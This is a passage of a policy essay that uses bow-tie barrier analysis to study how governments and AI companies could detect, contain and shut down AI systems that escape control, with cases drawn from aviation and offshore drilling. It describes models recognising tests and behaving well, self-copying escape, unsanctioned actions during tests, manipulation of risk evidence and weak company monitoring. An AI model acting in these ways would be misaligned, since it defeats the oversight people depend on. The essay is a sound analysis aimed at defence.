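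An earlier series of games in the United States did include such a system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario played four times with different groups, including current and former senior officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

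The players' first difficulty was choosing a response before they knew who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to deter further aggression. If it was an AI system, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they didn't think they could do both. They also thought the government would be poor at shutting down vulnerable machines, and they had no good list of what to unplug. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications everyone would need to coordinate.

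It is useful for governments to agree in advance on measures that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. They can then act without waiting for investigators to identify the attacker.

Europe rehearses the last barrier on this line on a far larger scale, though without an AI system as the attacker. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in June in which more than 5,000 people responded to simulated attacks on ports and railways. A port that can keep cargo moving after a criminal attack is also better prepared for an attack by an AI system, but the exercise had little to do with finding and stopping such a system.

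AI companies also hold exercises, but theirs focus on political backlash. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) cites an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a disaster. They expect the disaster to be a cyberattack that takes down something like banking or the internet. These exercises may protect the companies, but they don't test any barrier on the diagram.

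### Control over institutions

The third consequence needs barriers in several countries at once, because a system with copies abroad would survive a shutdown at home. Governments have no public agreement for carrying out a joint shutdown, and the rehearsals suggest they couldn't negotiate one during the emergency.

If that barrier fails, the only protection left is institutions whose staff can still do the work without AI. An army that hands its supply planning to AI may still have officers who remember the old procedures for a few years, until they retire. Any institution could test this barrier with an annual drill without AI, as in the electricity grid example.

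The table compares the time each barrier has with the best available sign of its speed.

| Barrier | It must finish before | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Host cuts off servers | The system copies itself elsewhere | No public test |
| Clean backups | The company deletes its last clean copy | No public test |
| Target's own defences | The intruder reaches something vital | Four and a half days at Hugging Face; about an hour at the software repository |
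| Forced shutdown | The copies outnumber the sites officials can find | Three days for Fable 5, with a developer that could comply |
| Manual operation | Fuel, cash or medicine runs out | Two-day exercises for ports and railways |
| Joint shutdown | The system reaches a country that won't act | Too slow in the European exercises |
| Institutions that can work without AI | The people who know how to do the work have left | No regular drills made public |

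### Why this side is thinner

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention. The frameworks have fairly clear triggers for holding back a model, but no plan for a model that copies itself out of the company and then fails to make itself more capable. Nobody would know how dangerous the copy was or who should deal with it, and the company, the cloud providers and the government might first discuss it during the incident.

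Mengesha's explanation is that a company that keeps an emergency team on standby, or agrees to slow down in response to a given signal, bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague because a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would each file what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. A public authority would compare the plans. It might discover, for example, that a cloud provider intends to wait for an official order while the ministry expects the provider to act alone. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they didn't act when their own threshold was met. On the bow-tie, the registry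 would be a degradation control for the forced shutdown, because it can reveal that those who should stop a system are waiting for one another, though it can't stop the system itself.

An organisation may have a response plan that it cannot carry out. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025 as part of its Athens Roundtable series. Under the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only", it reports that many organisations have never tested their plans, and that their staff may have had no training or have forgotten it. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, require regular drills. The Future Society presents these points as ideas that gathered notable support at the meeting, not as a consensus.

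In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The European officials encountered the same problem a year later. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

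### How each side changes the value of the other

A thin right side would matter less if the left side were nearly perfect. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is a product:

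$$P = p_{\text{prevention}} \times p_{\text{response}} \times p_{\text{resilience}}$$

where each factor is the chance that the layer fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Suppose these chances are 0.01 a year, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 0.0045 a year. Lowering the chance that response fails from 0.9 to 0.8 saves 0.0005 a year. If prevention were ten times worse, the same improvement would save ten times as much. Good prevention therefore makes a fixed improvement in response less valuable, and the reverse is also true.

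However, halving any of the three factors halves the product, so the next dollar is best spent on the factor that is cheapest to halve. That is often the layer people have neglected, because easy improvements are still available there. Mengesha makes a similar case but accepts that prevention remains the better investment overall against existential risk.

Prevention also affects which cases reach the mitigating barriers on the right side. Imagine 100 losses of control, of which 80 involve clumsy systems and 20 involve very capable ones. The mitigating barriers stop 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, so 8 clumsy and 18 capable systems go on to do serious harm. Suppose better monitoring then prevents three quarters of the clumsy cases and none of the capable ones. Losses of control fall by 60 per cent, from 100 to 40, but 2 clumsy and 18 capable systems still do serious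 harm, so those cases fall by only 23 per cent, from 26 to 20. The mitigating barriers are unchanged, but they now stop half of the cases that reach them instead of 74 per cent.

### Can anything stop a more capable system?

Some people think the mitigating barriers on the right side of the bow-tie are pointless against highly capable systems. Gruetzemacher attributes the lack of research on these barriers to an assumption that loss of control is unmanageable, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent opponents of building superhuman AI. The argument is that a system that plans better than its operators can also foresee their emergency plan, so it will behave well until the plan can no longer work. On this view, the shutdown has already failed by the time people notice the top event, so only prevention can help.

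The other side expects most losses of control to be partial and early. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, describes a gradual loss as more likely than a sudden one. In August, IST rated the summer's incidents at level 2 on a scale whose top level, 5, means that people's corrective measures no longer work. The agents were fixated on finishing a task and showed no sign of a broader goal. Stix and colleagues add that ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment, and a malfunctioning system would not be trying to outwit the emergency services.

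More researchers now plan for prevention to fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, made societal resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was insufficient. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life.

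The second view better fits damage inside the developer's own systems. A system that has not gone beyond them is probably limited or in an early stage, and an outside host can cut it off. Even a highly capable system can't alter a backup on a disconnected disk, though it may have tampered with the data before somebody made the copy.

The two sides are more evenly matched on damage to outside infrastructure. The target's defences and a forced shutdown can work against the agents of 2026, which left thousands of traces and ran on hardware that people could find. They would be much less effective against a system that hid its copies first. Manual operation would be more effective against such a system, because staff who can run a hospital on paper don't need to know where the attacker is or how capable it is.

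The sceptics' case is strongest for the third consequence. If a very capable system has taken hold of several governments' computers, a joint shutdown depends on officials who may be relying on information it has forged. Even if the prediction that control will slip away gradually is right, the barriers may still fail. People would have years to respond, but the loss may never set off an alarm, and during those years they may forget how to do without the system or stop wanting to.

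Gruetzemacher argues that nobody has to outsmart the system if physical and mathematical limits constrain its options. Robots could require regular authorisation from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software can't bypass it. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown. Like the bund at Buncefield, these barriers have to be in place long before the event. The system's intelligence also makes less difference to how well they work. The system could still persuade the people who control these safeguards, which Gruetzemacher treats as a separate problem. Experts would also have to draw up and maintain a full list of such safeguards, and it is unclear which organisation could manage that.

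## How can the weaknesses of an institutional barrier be found?

Most barriers on both sides of the working bow-tie are rated "partly" or "unknown". A minister can see from these ratings that something may be wrong, but not what to repair.

Engineers require the description of a degradation factor to include the underlying reason. Primatech's *Challenges in Constructing Bow Tie Diagrams*, a note from a process safety consultancy, gives the example of a dike, a wall like the bund at Buncefield, whose drain valve has been left open. Nobody can choose a remedy from the description "Maintenance procedure not followed". If the mechanic doesn't close the valve because of task overload, the manager can hire a second mechanic or move the job to a quieter shift, but hiring won't help if the mechanic never learned where the valve was.

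An analyst can keep asking why a barrier is weak until the answer is something a particular person could change. "The regulator is weak" is too vague to act on, but a finance minister could act on "The regulator's two lawyers can't defend an order against a company with two hundred." "AI companies compete" explains a great deal, but nobody at a testing body can change it.

Primatech recommends using degradation factors sparingly, for the barriers that matter most.

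### Controls with weaknesses of their own

The measure that protects a barrier can also fail. In a multi-level bow-tie, the analyst moves the degradation control into the position of a barrier and draws the conditions that weaken it, with further controls against those. For the switch on Tank 912, it would look like this:

```
LEVEL 1   Test lever left out of place    --> Padlock                  --> High-level switch

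LEVEL 2   Installer thinks the padlock    --> Supplier's instructions  --> Padlock
          only prevents tampering
```

The first level might lead a manager to order more padlocks, while the second leads to a page of instructions.

Levels can be added indefinitely, but each tends to matter less than the one before. Suppose that in half of all years, salaries at a public testing body fall so far behind the companies' that testers leave. A special pay scale prevents this, but the finance ministry fails to renew it one year in five, so the yearly chance that testers leave is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. A long-term pay agreement that prevents half of those failures lowers this to 0.05. Protecting the agreement so that it works three times in four would lower it to 0.025. The pay scale lowers the yearly chance by 0.4, the agreement by 0.05 and the last measure by 0.025, so two levels are usually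 enough.

CCPS lists reasons why the automatic shut-off on a tank might fail. It may never have been installed because nobody identified the need for it, nobody may inspect it, or a technician may put it back into service wrongly after maintenance. Laws can fail in the same ways. A testing law may never have covered models that a company uses only internally, and a ministry may lose a legal power by accident when it reorganises.

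### Twenty-one questions

An institution has no valve to inspect, so an analyst needs a systematic way to think of reasons. The division of a barrier into detecting, deciding and acting provides a start. To do any of these jobs, people need information, legal authority, skill, money, independence, time and willingness. Seven needs for each of three jobs make 21 questions, and the procedure is short:

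1. Write down which office detects the danger, which decides and which acts. (Sometimes there is none, which is a different problem.)
2. For each office, ask what would happen if it lacked each of the seven.
3. Turn every plausible answer into a sentence that includes a reason.
4. Look for evidence that the reason exists.
5. Choose a control for each factor that the evidence supports, and ask what could weaken that control.

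Budgets and vacancy lists show whether an office has money and skilled staff. Court cases show whether its legal authority survives a challenge, and missed deadlines suggest that it lacks time. Audits can show whether information reaches the people who need it. Independence and willingness are less well documented, so the best evidence for them is often testimony.

If there is no evidence either way, the barrier's condition is unknown, and CCPS marks it in white so that nobody mistakes it for green. CCPS also has an optional black for a barrier that somebody has switched off, which would suit the safeguards Anthropic disabled for its security tests.

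### Two regulators that failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should have been a barrier, because no airline could fly the aircraft until the agency approved its design.

American law allowed the FAA to delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans in 2012 and nearly nine in ten by late 2016.

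The FAA lacked information about MCAS. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers did not learn what had changed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. In its 2020 final report, the House transportation committee found that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

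These employees also lacked independence. In Boeing's own internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA had evidence of the danger after the first crash. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and 157 people died in the second crash.

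"The FAA delegated too much" is too vague to help identify a control, as is "procedure not followed". A better degradation factor would be "FAA engineers don't hear about a dangerous change, because the people who should report it work for the manufacturer and fear for their careers". That suggests controls such as having the FAA approve the individuals who do delegated work and banning the manufacturer from pressuring them. Congress passed both measures in December 2020.

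The offshore drilling regulator had a different weakness, a conflict of interest. On 20 April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing oil for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service regulated drilling safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. An official who delayed a project for safety reasons also delayed that income. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that revenue had become the agency's dominant objective.

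The commission also traced how this affected the agency's work. The agency's resources shrank in the 1990s just as companies moved into deeper water. It had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test, which shows whether the cement has sealed a well, and the crew misread such a test a few hours before the blowout. In 1991 the agency first considered requiring companies to run formal safety management systems, but it did not issue a binding rule until October 2010, six months after the disaster. A separate Interior Department review counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

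Outsiders could not easily see that the FAA lacked information, but anyone could have noticed the drilling regulator's shrinking budget, small number of inspectors and unfinished rule. The Interior Department later split the drilling regulator into separate bodies for safety, leasing and revenue. This removed a reason to go easy on the companies, but the new safety body still had to find inspectors.

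### A public tester, taken apart

The table applies the procedure to the government body from earlier, which tests models before release and can block them. It lists 11 of the more plausible answers. The factors are hypothetical, though several resemble what went wrong at the two American regulators.

| Job and missing need | Degradation factor | Degradation control | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
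| Detect: information | The developer submits an early version, because the law lets it choose which one. | Testers compare a digital fingerprint of the tested and released versions. | The released model scores differently. |
| Detect: information | The model recognises the test and behaves well. | Testers make tests resemble ordinary work. | The model mentions tests in its written reasoning. |
| Detect: skill | Testers leave because companies pay three times as much. | Special pay scale | Vacancies; short careers |
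| Detect: independence | The body reuses the developer's tests, because it can't afford to write its own. | Separate budget for new tests | The two lists of tests overlap. |
| Detect: time | The developer gives full access only days before launch, because the legal deadline runs from its first notice. | The deadline runs from full access. | Testers cut tests short. |
| Decide: authority | The developer argues that the law covers only commercial release. | The law expressly covers internal use. | Letters and lawsuits about the body's powers |
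| Decide: independence | The minister in charge also has to attract AI investment. | Separate agency, with a director on a fixed term | The director reverses decisions after meetings with the minister. |
| Decide: willingness | The director fears blame for delaying a harmless model, because that cost appears first. | A failed test blocks the model unless the director signs a published exception. | Many failed tests, no blocked models |
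| Act: authority | A court suspends the order during an appeal. | The law keeps orders in force during appeals. | Suspended orders in similar cases |
| Act: money | The developer ignores the order, because the fine is smaller than the profit. | Fines grow with revenue. | Companies pay fines and carry on. |
| Act: time | Cloud providers don't know whose orders to obey. | Annual drill with the providers | Hours from order to shutdown in the last drill |

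An analyst then has to decide which weakness to repair first. In the earlier invented example, the body's chances of detecting, deciding and acting successfully were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Because it needs all three, cutting any one of these chances by a quarter has the same effect, raising the failure probability from 0.316 to

$$1 - 0.75 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95) = 0.487$$

The importance of a weakness depends only on how likely it is and how much protection it would remove. Suppose that there is a 60 per cent chance that resignations cut detection by a quarter this year, and a 10 per cent chance that a court suspends all the body's orders. The expected loss of protection is 15 per cent from the resignations and 10 per cent from the court, so fixing the pay scale should come first if the two repairs cost the same. A rough ordering like this is enough. CCPS advises against elaborate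 scores for barriers because they take a long time to build and people can game them.

A public tester can also create the danger it is looking for. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. Leaving internet access on was the institute's standard practice for such tests, but it no longer is. An auditor could have found this weakness by reading the test settings, without studying the model.

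CCPS recommends that the team meet regularly to review the barriers, examining a few in depth each time so that it covers them all within a year. One of CCPS's questions for these meetings is whether it is safe to keep operating. A testing body that has lost half its staff would have to ask whether to approve fewer models or test each one less thoroughly. If the law allows a release whenever the body doesn't object in time, the body can't choose the safer option of approving fewer models.

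### A codebook of governance failures

*GPS-BENCH* (2026), by Le, Bui and colleagues, is mainly a test of how well language models predict the effects of AI policies. Its appendix also contains a codebook of ways in which governance measures fail, based on 57 cases with a quoted source for each. Thirty of the cases are historical and come from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. The codebook has seven categories:

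- **foreign free-riding:** the actor that matters is outside the country's jurisdiction
- **enforcement gap:** people can see a violation, but nobody has the authority to act on it
- **capability leakage:** a dangerous capability escapes the company or state that held it
- **open-weight proliferation:** copies of a published model spread beyond recall
- **governance lag:** the danger changes faster than the rules
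- **rivalry acceleration:** competitors speed up because they can't verify each other's restraint
- **systemic dependency:** many users rely on one component and have no fallback

Le and colleagues then score a measure on six conditions and multiply the scores:

$$C = r \times a \times v \times e \times t \times h$$

An institutional barrier can be scored on relevance, coverage of the right actors, verification, enforcement, timeliness and containment. A score near zero on any one of these leaves the barrier open to failure, however high the other scores are. The combined result is useful only for finding the weakest condition and is not a probability.

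One of their worked examples concerns tests for dangerous capabilities before release. If the test happens only once, the model may gain new abilities afterwards through further training or better tools. If the developer runs it without an audit, the developer can pick an easy test. If only domestic developers have to run it, a foreign one can release an untested model. Each of these weaknesses needs a different repair. The first is missing from the table above because the 21 questions are about what people lack, so they can miss a test that everyone carries out properly but that is out of date a month later.

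Similarly, if the authority that receives incident reports can't order a pause, better forms and lower reporting thresholds only give it more information it can't act on.

The codebook is better for identifying the type of failure than for finding the weak link. Le and colleagues compared its results with labels they derived by fixed rules from 26 reports in a public database of AI incidents. The first or second category assigned with the codebook matched the label in 20 cases, but the weak link matched in only about five. When the researchers allowed the answer "other", 19 of the 26 incidents fitted no category, mostly because they were product faults, not governance failures.

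The codebook was also checked against official inquiries into eight historical failures, and it identified the same weak link as the inquiry in four. A language model given only neutral facts matched the inquiry in five of the eight. It also matched in all three scandals in a second set, which involved automated decisions, such as those of the British Post Office's Horizon system. These cases are famous, so the model's training data may have included accounts of the inquiries.

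The codebook classifies the Boeing case as an "enforcement gap", but the FAA had the authority to refuse approval and to ground the aircraft. In the comparison with the inquiries, Le and colleagues identify verification as the weak link instead, which fits the evidence better. An official who relied on the codebook's category might give the FAA more powers, even though it needed a way to learn what Boeing's engineers knew.

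The codebook is therefore a useful list of reminders for frontier AI but poor evidence about where a particular law will fail. It also can't be used to estimate how often such laws fail, because Le and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate failures.

### A stress test of university policies

Poudyal's *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tests written rules by applying them to increasingly difficult situations. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and wrote 15 scenarios, giving 75 university-scenario pairs. In each set of three scenarios, an AI system first helps a person with a task, then does a limited task for them, and finally acts on its own authority. For example, a student might use AI for help with a draft, have it produce an assignment, or leave it to complete a whole semester's work.

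For each case, Poudyal scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six questions, including whether somebody has the authority to decide, whether an affected person can follow a procedure, and whether safeguards cover the main risks. Poudyal didn't average the scores, because a good statement of principle can't make up for the lack of a decision-maker. One serious gap makes the case "indeterminate", meaning the documents don't lead to an accountable decision.

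| What the AI system does | Cases with a usable answer | Indeterminate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a person | 16 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Does a limited task | 4 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Acts on its own authority | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| All | 20 of 75 | 55 of 75 (73.3 per cent) |

The documents named a responsible role in every case, but in 50 cases they gave that role too few criteria or too little procedure to decide the matter. No case failed because the rules contradicted each other. In terms of the 21 questions, an office was supposed to decide but lacked usable authority, so appointing an AI officer would not by itself fix the problem.

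The 73.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the threshold Poudyal chose. In 30 of the 55 indeterminate cases, the thin description of the role was the only serious gap, and some of these might pass under a more lenient rule. Poudyal also wrote the scenarios and scored every case without a second coder. The study covers only public documents, so it may miss internal procedures at a university, or staff who would deal sensibly with a new problem.

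None of this measures how well governments or AI companies would control a frontier model, but the method would transfer easily. An analyst could test an emergency law against a model on its developer's servers, then a copy at a foreign cloud provider, then copies on thousands of home computers. The law fails at the first step where it no longer specifies when and how a named official should act. This test takes a few weeks of reading, but a law that passes the test could still fail in practice for lack of staff or willingness.

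### What outsiders learned about Anthropic's monitoring

Good evidence about a company's barriers is usually inside the company. In October 2026, three members of the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They inferred from some examples withheld from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

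Outsiders who had rated this barrier from the public report would therefore have rated it too highly. Other companies' reports probably have the same bias, since companies have more reason to withhold embarrassing examples than flattering ones. A rating based on a company's own publications is best treated as an upper limit.

The monitoring may also act too late to be a complete barrier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring that reviews activity afterwards from measures that can block an action, such as confining a model or having someone review its code changes. The report's listed limitations also include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

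Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can expose a weakness before they have seen the evidence. After the OpenAI incidents in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records from models that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and found the fourth incident in the missed set. The gap might have lasted longer without METR's request. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the company found no further case as serious.

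METR's own reliability as a control is open to dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks the independence and staff to be one, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to Gyges, such ties would often disqualify a financial auditor.

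The point about authority is correct, so METR is a degradation control, not a barrier. The record on independence is better than Gyges expected. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR published an unflattering conclusion. The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

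METR had much more access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company that doesn't notice when its models cross a threshold can't follow a rule that depends on that threshold, even if it wants to. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from this review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

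Staffing remains a fair concern. Six people can't check hundreds of millions of records, so they have to rely partly on the company's tools and staff to find the right ones. An FAA office of a few dozen people depended on Boeing's employees in much the same way.

### When safety staff leave

Resignations are another source of evidence, especially about willingness. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years, during which he led the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant, and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that the company's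 trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. The News International also reported that OpenAI was pausing training at the time, so its schedule was not completely fixed.

Robinson repeated his criticism to Simon (2026) on American public radio, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. A "broken culture" is as hard to repair as a procedure that somebody didn't follow. His remark about the rush between launches is more useful, because it suggests the people who detect dangers lack time. An auditor could check this by recording how many days passed between the final test results and each launch, and how often a bad result delayed a launch. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether testers have enough time, because a company can improve its safeguards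 every month and still give them too few days.

People who resign in public are also an unusual sample. They are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, and they may not know about changes made after they left. But staff who share their concerns may keep quiet to protect their jobs. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's departure. Even justified dismissals could make other staff more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

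Boeing's survey was more useful because it also reached the people who stayed. Its results were available nearly two years before the first crash. An outside body could run an anonymous survey each year of the safety staff at every frontier developer, asking the same two questions: whether they have felt pressure to approve something, and whether they would be afraid to report it.

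## How does one failure reach several barriers, and what does that do to the numbers?

A company that gives its testers too little time before a launch probably also rushes the people who run its monitoring. The bow-tie diagram shows testing and monitoring as two barriers, and the calculation multiplies their chances of failure as if they were independent, but one management decision has weakened both. A single condition that makes several barriers fail together is a **common cause**.

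Industrial bow-ties have long had this problem. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* (2013), a talk at an American process safety congress, warned that many diagrams broke the rule that barriers must be independent. It added that a company's management or safety culture can link barriers that engineers would normally consider independent.

Rausand's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology) divide a common cause into two parts. The root cause explains why one device failed, and the coupling factor explains why others failed too. For example, if one technician sets every pressure sensor in a plant wrongly, the wrong setting is the root cause and having the same technician set them all is the coupling factor.

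In a cascade, by contrast, the first failure shifts its load onto another barrier, which then fails as well. If a public testing body loses half its staff and lets more dangerous models through, the companies' monitoring teams have more to watch and may miss an alarm. Common causes and cascades both create **escalation paths**, the routes by which one failure spreads to other barriers or leads to a worse consequence.

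### The beta factor

Engineers usually put common causes into the arithmetic with a single number, β (beta), the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each barrier fails with probability $p$, the shared cause disables all of them with probability $\beta p$, and each fails by itself with probability $(1-\beta)p$. The chance that three barriers all fail is then about

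$$P \approx (1-\beta)^3 p^3 + \beta p$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that all three barriers fail is 0.0007 + 0.01, or about 0.011. If the barriers were independent, it would be 0.001. When one failure in ten is shared, all three barriers are therefore about eleven times as likely to fail together.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three barriers all fail | Four barriers all fail |
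|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.0107 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 0.0501 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

When barriers share even a few of their failures, separating them reduces risk more than adding another barrier. If three barriers are fully independent, a fourth cuts the risk by a factor of ten, but at β = 0.1 it cuts the risk by only about 6 per cent. Halving β to 0.05 instead cuts it by 45 per cent.

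The international standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β in automatic safety equipment, such as whether different people maintain the devices. β comes out between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the computers that make the decision, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Institutions have no such checklist. Two offices that rely on the same company for their information probably share more of their failures than two valves do, so 10 per cent seems a low guess.

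The model is crude. It allows barriers to fail singly or all together, but never two out of three. It also leaves out timing, although a shared cause doesn't always affect every barrier at once. In Rausand's example, gas detectors in a damp room may fail long after one another. An inspector who finds the first failed detector can still protect the rest, just as a director who loses one tester to a better-paid job can still raise the others' salaries. If analysts can identify a shared cause, they can enter it separately in the calculation and keep β for the causes nobody has identified.

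### What the barriers rest on

Analysts find coupling factors by looking for similarities between barriers, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. For institutions, they can use a matrix with a row for each barrier and a column for each thing the barriers need. Each cell should name the source of what the barrier needs, because a filled column points to a common cause only if the barriers depend on the same source. Every barrier needs money, for example, but a cut in the European Union's budget doesn't affect a company's monitoring.

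The matrix below covers six barriers from the working bow-tie, for one developer.

| Barrier | Evidence | Money | Law | Staff | Political support | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests and stop rule | Developer | Developer | None needed | Developer | None needed | Developer's models |
| Monitoring and halt | Developer | Developer | None needed | Developer | None needed | Developer's models |
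| European Commission's power to restrict a model | Developer, plus the Commission's own tests | EU budget | AI Act | Commission | EU governments | Unknown |
| Washington's power to withdraw a model | Developer, plus outsiders such as Amazon | US budget | Export control law | US officials | White House | Unknown |
| Host cuts off servers | Developer's phone call | Host | Contract | Host | None needed | Unknown |
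| Target's own defences | Target | Target | None needed | Target | None needed | Target's choice |

The developer appears in five of the six cells under "Evidence", so its evidence is the most widespread common cause in the table. If the developer doesn't notice that a model is dangerous, its stop rule isn't triggered, nobody calls the host, and the two governments have to find the danger by themselves. The laws and budgets are more varied, so no single parliamentary vote would remove both government barriers.

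The matrix also shows why several layers of safeguards inside one company protect less than they seem to. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its approach as "defense in depth", with alignment, isolated research environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. These layers work in different ways, so a technical fault in one may leave the others intact. But the same executives fund all of these layers and can weaken them all.

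A document can also be a common cause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the British research centre GovAI writes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European requirements, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI has been rewriting that framework since August. A mistake in the new text could weaken both the company's stop rule and its compliance in California and the EU.

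Barriers can also depend on the same staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company's tests and the evidence outsiders get from them both depend on that team, so if the report is right, one reorganisation affected both barriers.

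Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) expects that once AI can automate AI research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. If they had, the threat itself would be a common cause of failure in the barriers that rely on that evidence.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), philosopher Leonard Dung and computer scientist Florian Mai use a similar matrix to check seven technical methods of aligning AI systems against seven conditions under which the methods could fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all their failure conditions, including early deception by the model and sudden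 jumps in capability. Two others, one of which builds AI that answers questions without pursuing goals, share far fewer, but they greatly reduce performance or require much more human labour, a drawback Dung and Mai call a "safety tax".

Their ratings are exploratory judgements, without experiments to measure how often methods fail together.

### How competition weakens several barriers

Competition between developers can weaken barriers at several companies, partly because two of the leading companies have safety rules that take their rivals' behaviour into account.

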